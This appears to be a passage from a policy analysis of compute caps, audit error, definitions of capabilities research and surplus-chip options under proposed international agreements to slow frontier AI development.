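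Some figures on compute allocation are already public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company now measures, and says that independent evaluators will monitor such figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in one week, AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of the company's research and development compute and safety work took about 6 per cent. Anthropic also discussed limiting the share available to research agents, which is the kind of limit an inference-only agreement would need. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that the company considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

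### Moving compute out of capabilities research

Dean and Larsen would use the disclosures to enforce a cap on capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more capable. The compute this frees would go mainly to customers. Their example company changes like this:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
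| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together fall from 66 to 20 per cent. The starting point is realistic, since Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A cap would mostly affect experiments, data generation and agents, because final training runs are a small part of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that they account for about 12 per cent at the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models.

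Cutting research compute by 70 per cent would slow research by much less than 70 per cent. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models the pace of research as proportional to the square root of the compute it uses. On that assumption, cutting research's share of compute from 66 to 20 per cent would leave research at 55 per cent of its original pace. Gan assumes the square root relationship rather than measuring it, and the true relationship could be weaker or stronger.

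A cap on research's share of compute also lets the amount of research computing grow as a company's total compute grows. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so a company with a 20 per cent cap would return to its pre-cap amount of research computing after about ten months. An international agreement that also froze the supply of chips would avoid this problem.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's draft agreement. They published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

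They also think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat, but only with checks beyond the four steps above. If the 6 per cent is a share of all compute, a company that reports 20 per cent for capabilities research might really be using 26. Under the square-root rule, its research would then go 14 per cent faster than the cap is meant to allow. An error of that size is tolerable if the policy is meant to slow research, but not if it is meant to stop it.

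### Which work counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities at all as AI research, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and a company's own use of inference to support any of these.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for a workable definition. Cutting the work it covers should substantially slow AI progress, companies should not be able to avoid it by relabelling projects, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three, but then the company could not use its remaining compute for safety research, and outsiders would lose access to its models. Westover and Sheffield therefore exclude narrow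 safety work and narrow product development. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they treat anything that uses little compute as negligible.

Small jobs aren't always negligible. A company looking for a kernel that makes its chatbot cheaper to serve would call the search product development, but its research agents run on the same chips and could use the same kernel. If the kernel makes inference 20 per cent faster, the agents do 20 per cent more work in the same number of chip-hours, and the disclosure doesn't change. The search would count as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's wording, which seems right but achieves little, because a kernel search of the size estimated earlier takes under 60 chip-hours. To hold the amount of research steady, managers would have to lower the cap whenever kernels improved.

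A general mathematics search is harder to label, because nobody knows beforehand what it will find. One option is to label searches by subject, so that searches for faster matrix multiplication or attention would count as AI research and searches for cap sets would not. This would sometimes mislabel a search, but mostly in the direction that Westover and Sheffield prefer.

The label matters less than who runs the search. If an outside customer runs it, the compute counts as serving customers unless the company later trains on the results. This applies whatever the subject, even if the customer is using an agent to look for a better optimiser. In Dean and Larsen's example, customer use grows from 19 to 51 per cent, so their proposal would move a lot of compute into the category where AI research is hardest to detect. This is a bigger problem for an inference-only agreement than any borderline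 case inside a company.

Safety research overlaps with capabilities research more than either of the other examples does. Chen and colleagues tested agents that looked for training methods that make models less deceptive, and a method that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful. If such work counts as capabilities research, it competes with other capabilities research for the same 20 per cent, and a company in a race might cut it first. If it doesn't count, companies have a reason to describe ordinary capabilities research as safety work.

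Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, avoid the question by requiring publication. In one of their options, a company would spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on outside customers and at least 25 per cent on "transparent" safety research, and would publish nearly all the code and results from that research. Auditors would check only that the company had published them. Companies would have little reason to pass off valuable capabilities research as safety research, since competitors could read it. As with Plan A, though, publication would also help the owners of unmonitored chips.

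### How many searches a share of a fleet allows

Proposing all the candidates for the recipe search described earlier takes about 28 hours on one H100. The world has around 20 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI was using roughly 10 to 15 per cent of them at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The table assumes a fleet of 2 million H100-equivalents, about what a company of OpenAI's size would have.

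| Share of the fleet proposing candidates | Searches per day | Pace of research under the square-root rule (1% = 1) | Best result from one day, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17,000 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 173,000 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 864,000 | 7.1 | 4.8 |

These counts are high estimates, because chips often generate text at less than the 40 per cent of peak speed assumed here, and the strongest models need more computation per token. Even a tenth as many searches would be a huge number. The 6 per cent audit error alone would be enough to hide about 100,000 searches a day on this fleet. So a cap can limit total research, but it can't prevent any particular search.

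Fifty times as many searches would bring less than fifty times as much progress. If every search works on the same problem and the results vary independently along a bell curve, the best result improves only from 4.0 to 4.8 standard deviations above the mean (last column). Spreading the searches over different problems would help, but researchers would take the most promising problems first, and some of the improvements would overlap.

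Testing limits the search for training recipes much more than inference does. The tests for one search take 833 chip-hours. If 10 per cent of inference went to research, testing one day's proposals would occupy 6 million H100s for a day, three times the whole fleet. The 16 unmonitored chips allowed by the draft agreement could test about 168 searches a year, and a single H100 working half the time could propose that many. Cutting the research share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would therefore make no difference to a small group that tests recipes on its own chips. It would matter much more for kernels and mathematics, where tests take little compute, and for large organisations with chips to spare for both inference and testing.

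The same percentage cap would also allow different amounts of research in different countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and notes that more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Equal percentage caps would preserve that ratio, so under the square-root rule American research would still go three times as fast as Chinese research. China might well insist on equal amounts of compute instead.

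A limit on the quality of research agents could supplement a limit on their number. One option is a deployment lag, which would let companies use a model for AI research only once it is, say, nine months old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and that using both would be best. But if an agreement has stopped large training runs, a nine-month lag has no effect after nine months, because every existing model is then old enough to use. A permanent ceiling on the capability of research agents would still work.

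Others would measure the resulting models instead of the compute that goes into research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He regards loss as an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss figures would not reflect methods that agents find at inference-only facilities during a freeze until someone used those methods to train a model.

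### Destroying, storing or using surplus chips

In Dean and Larsen's example, 46 per cent of the company's compute moves out of capabilities research. In a fleet of 2 million H100-equivalents, that is 920,000, and an agreement that stopped large training runs would free many more. The owners could destroy these chips, store them switched off or use them to run approved models.

| Choice | Capacity for searches | Reversibility | Benefits of AI use |
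|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | Gone until factories make new chips | Very slow | Lost |
| Store switched off | None while the chips are off | Fast, unless someone else controls the chips | Lost until the chips are back on |
| Run approved models | Up to 795,000 searches a day on 920,000 chips | Immediate | Kept and probably increased |

Destroying the chips gives the most lasting protection, because nobody could use them for AI research if the agreement collapsed. It is also expensive, since the 920,000 chips would be worth around $29 billion at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

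Destroying known chips would make hidden ones more important. Plan A estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. In a world fleet of 20 million, that would leave 300,000 hidden. If governments destroyed nine tenths of the chips they had found, the hidden ones would make up 13 per cent of those left. A government that suspected its rival of hiding chips would probably refuse to destroy its own.

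Storing chips lets governments change their minds later. It would also be much easier for inspectors to confirm that a chip is off than to work out what a running chip is doing. The main danger is that an owner who leaves the agreement can switch the chips back on within days. Keeping them under joint guard or in a third country would slow the owner down. Stored chips also lose value as better ones appear, though less quickly if the agreement slows chip development.

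If approved models can keep running, companies and the public keep the benefits that make an agreement acceptable to them. IFP favours moving compute from risky automated research to inference, new applications and safety work, and warns that a ban on data centres would also prevent people from using AI to solve other problems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest temporarily pausing development by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers.

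Some surplus chips would not be used straight away. Gan cites a warning in Anthropic's filing that the company might be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, which could happen with chips bought for training. Extra customer use also carries the risk described above. If customers used only 1 per cent of the 920,000 chips for AI research, they could still run about 8,000 searches a day.

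These choices can be combined. Approved models could run on as many chips as customers need, under a cap on research, while the remaining chips stay in storage. That would keep most of the benefits and remove the spare capacity that could otherwise run additional searches at almost no extra cost. Destruction makes more sense for chips that inspectors could not guard, or as a penalty for hiding chips.
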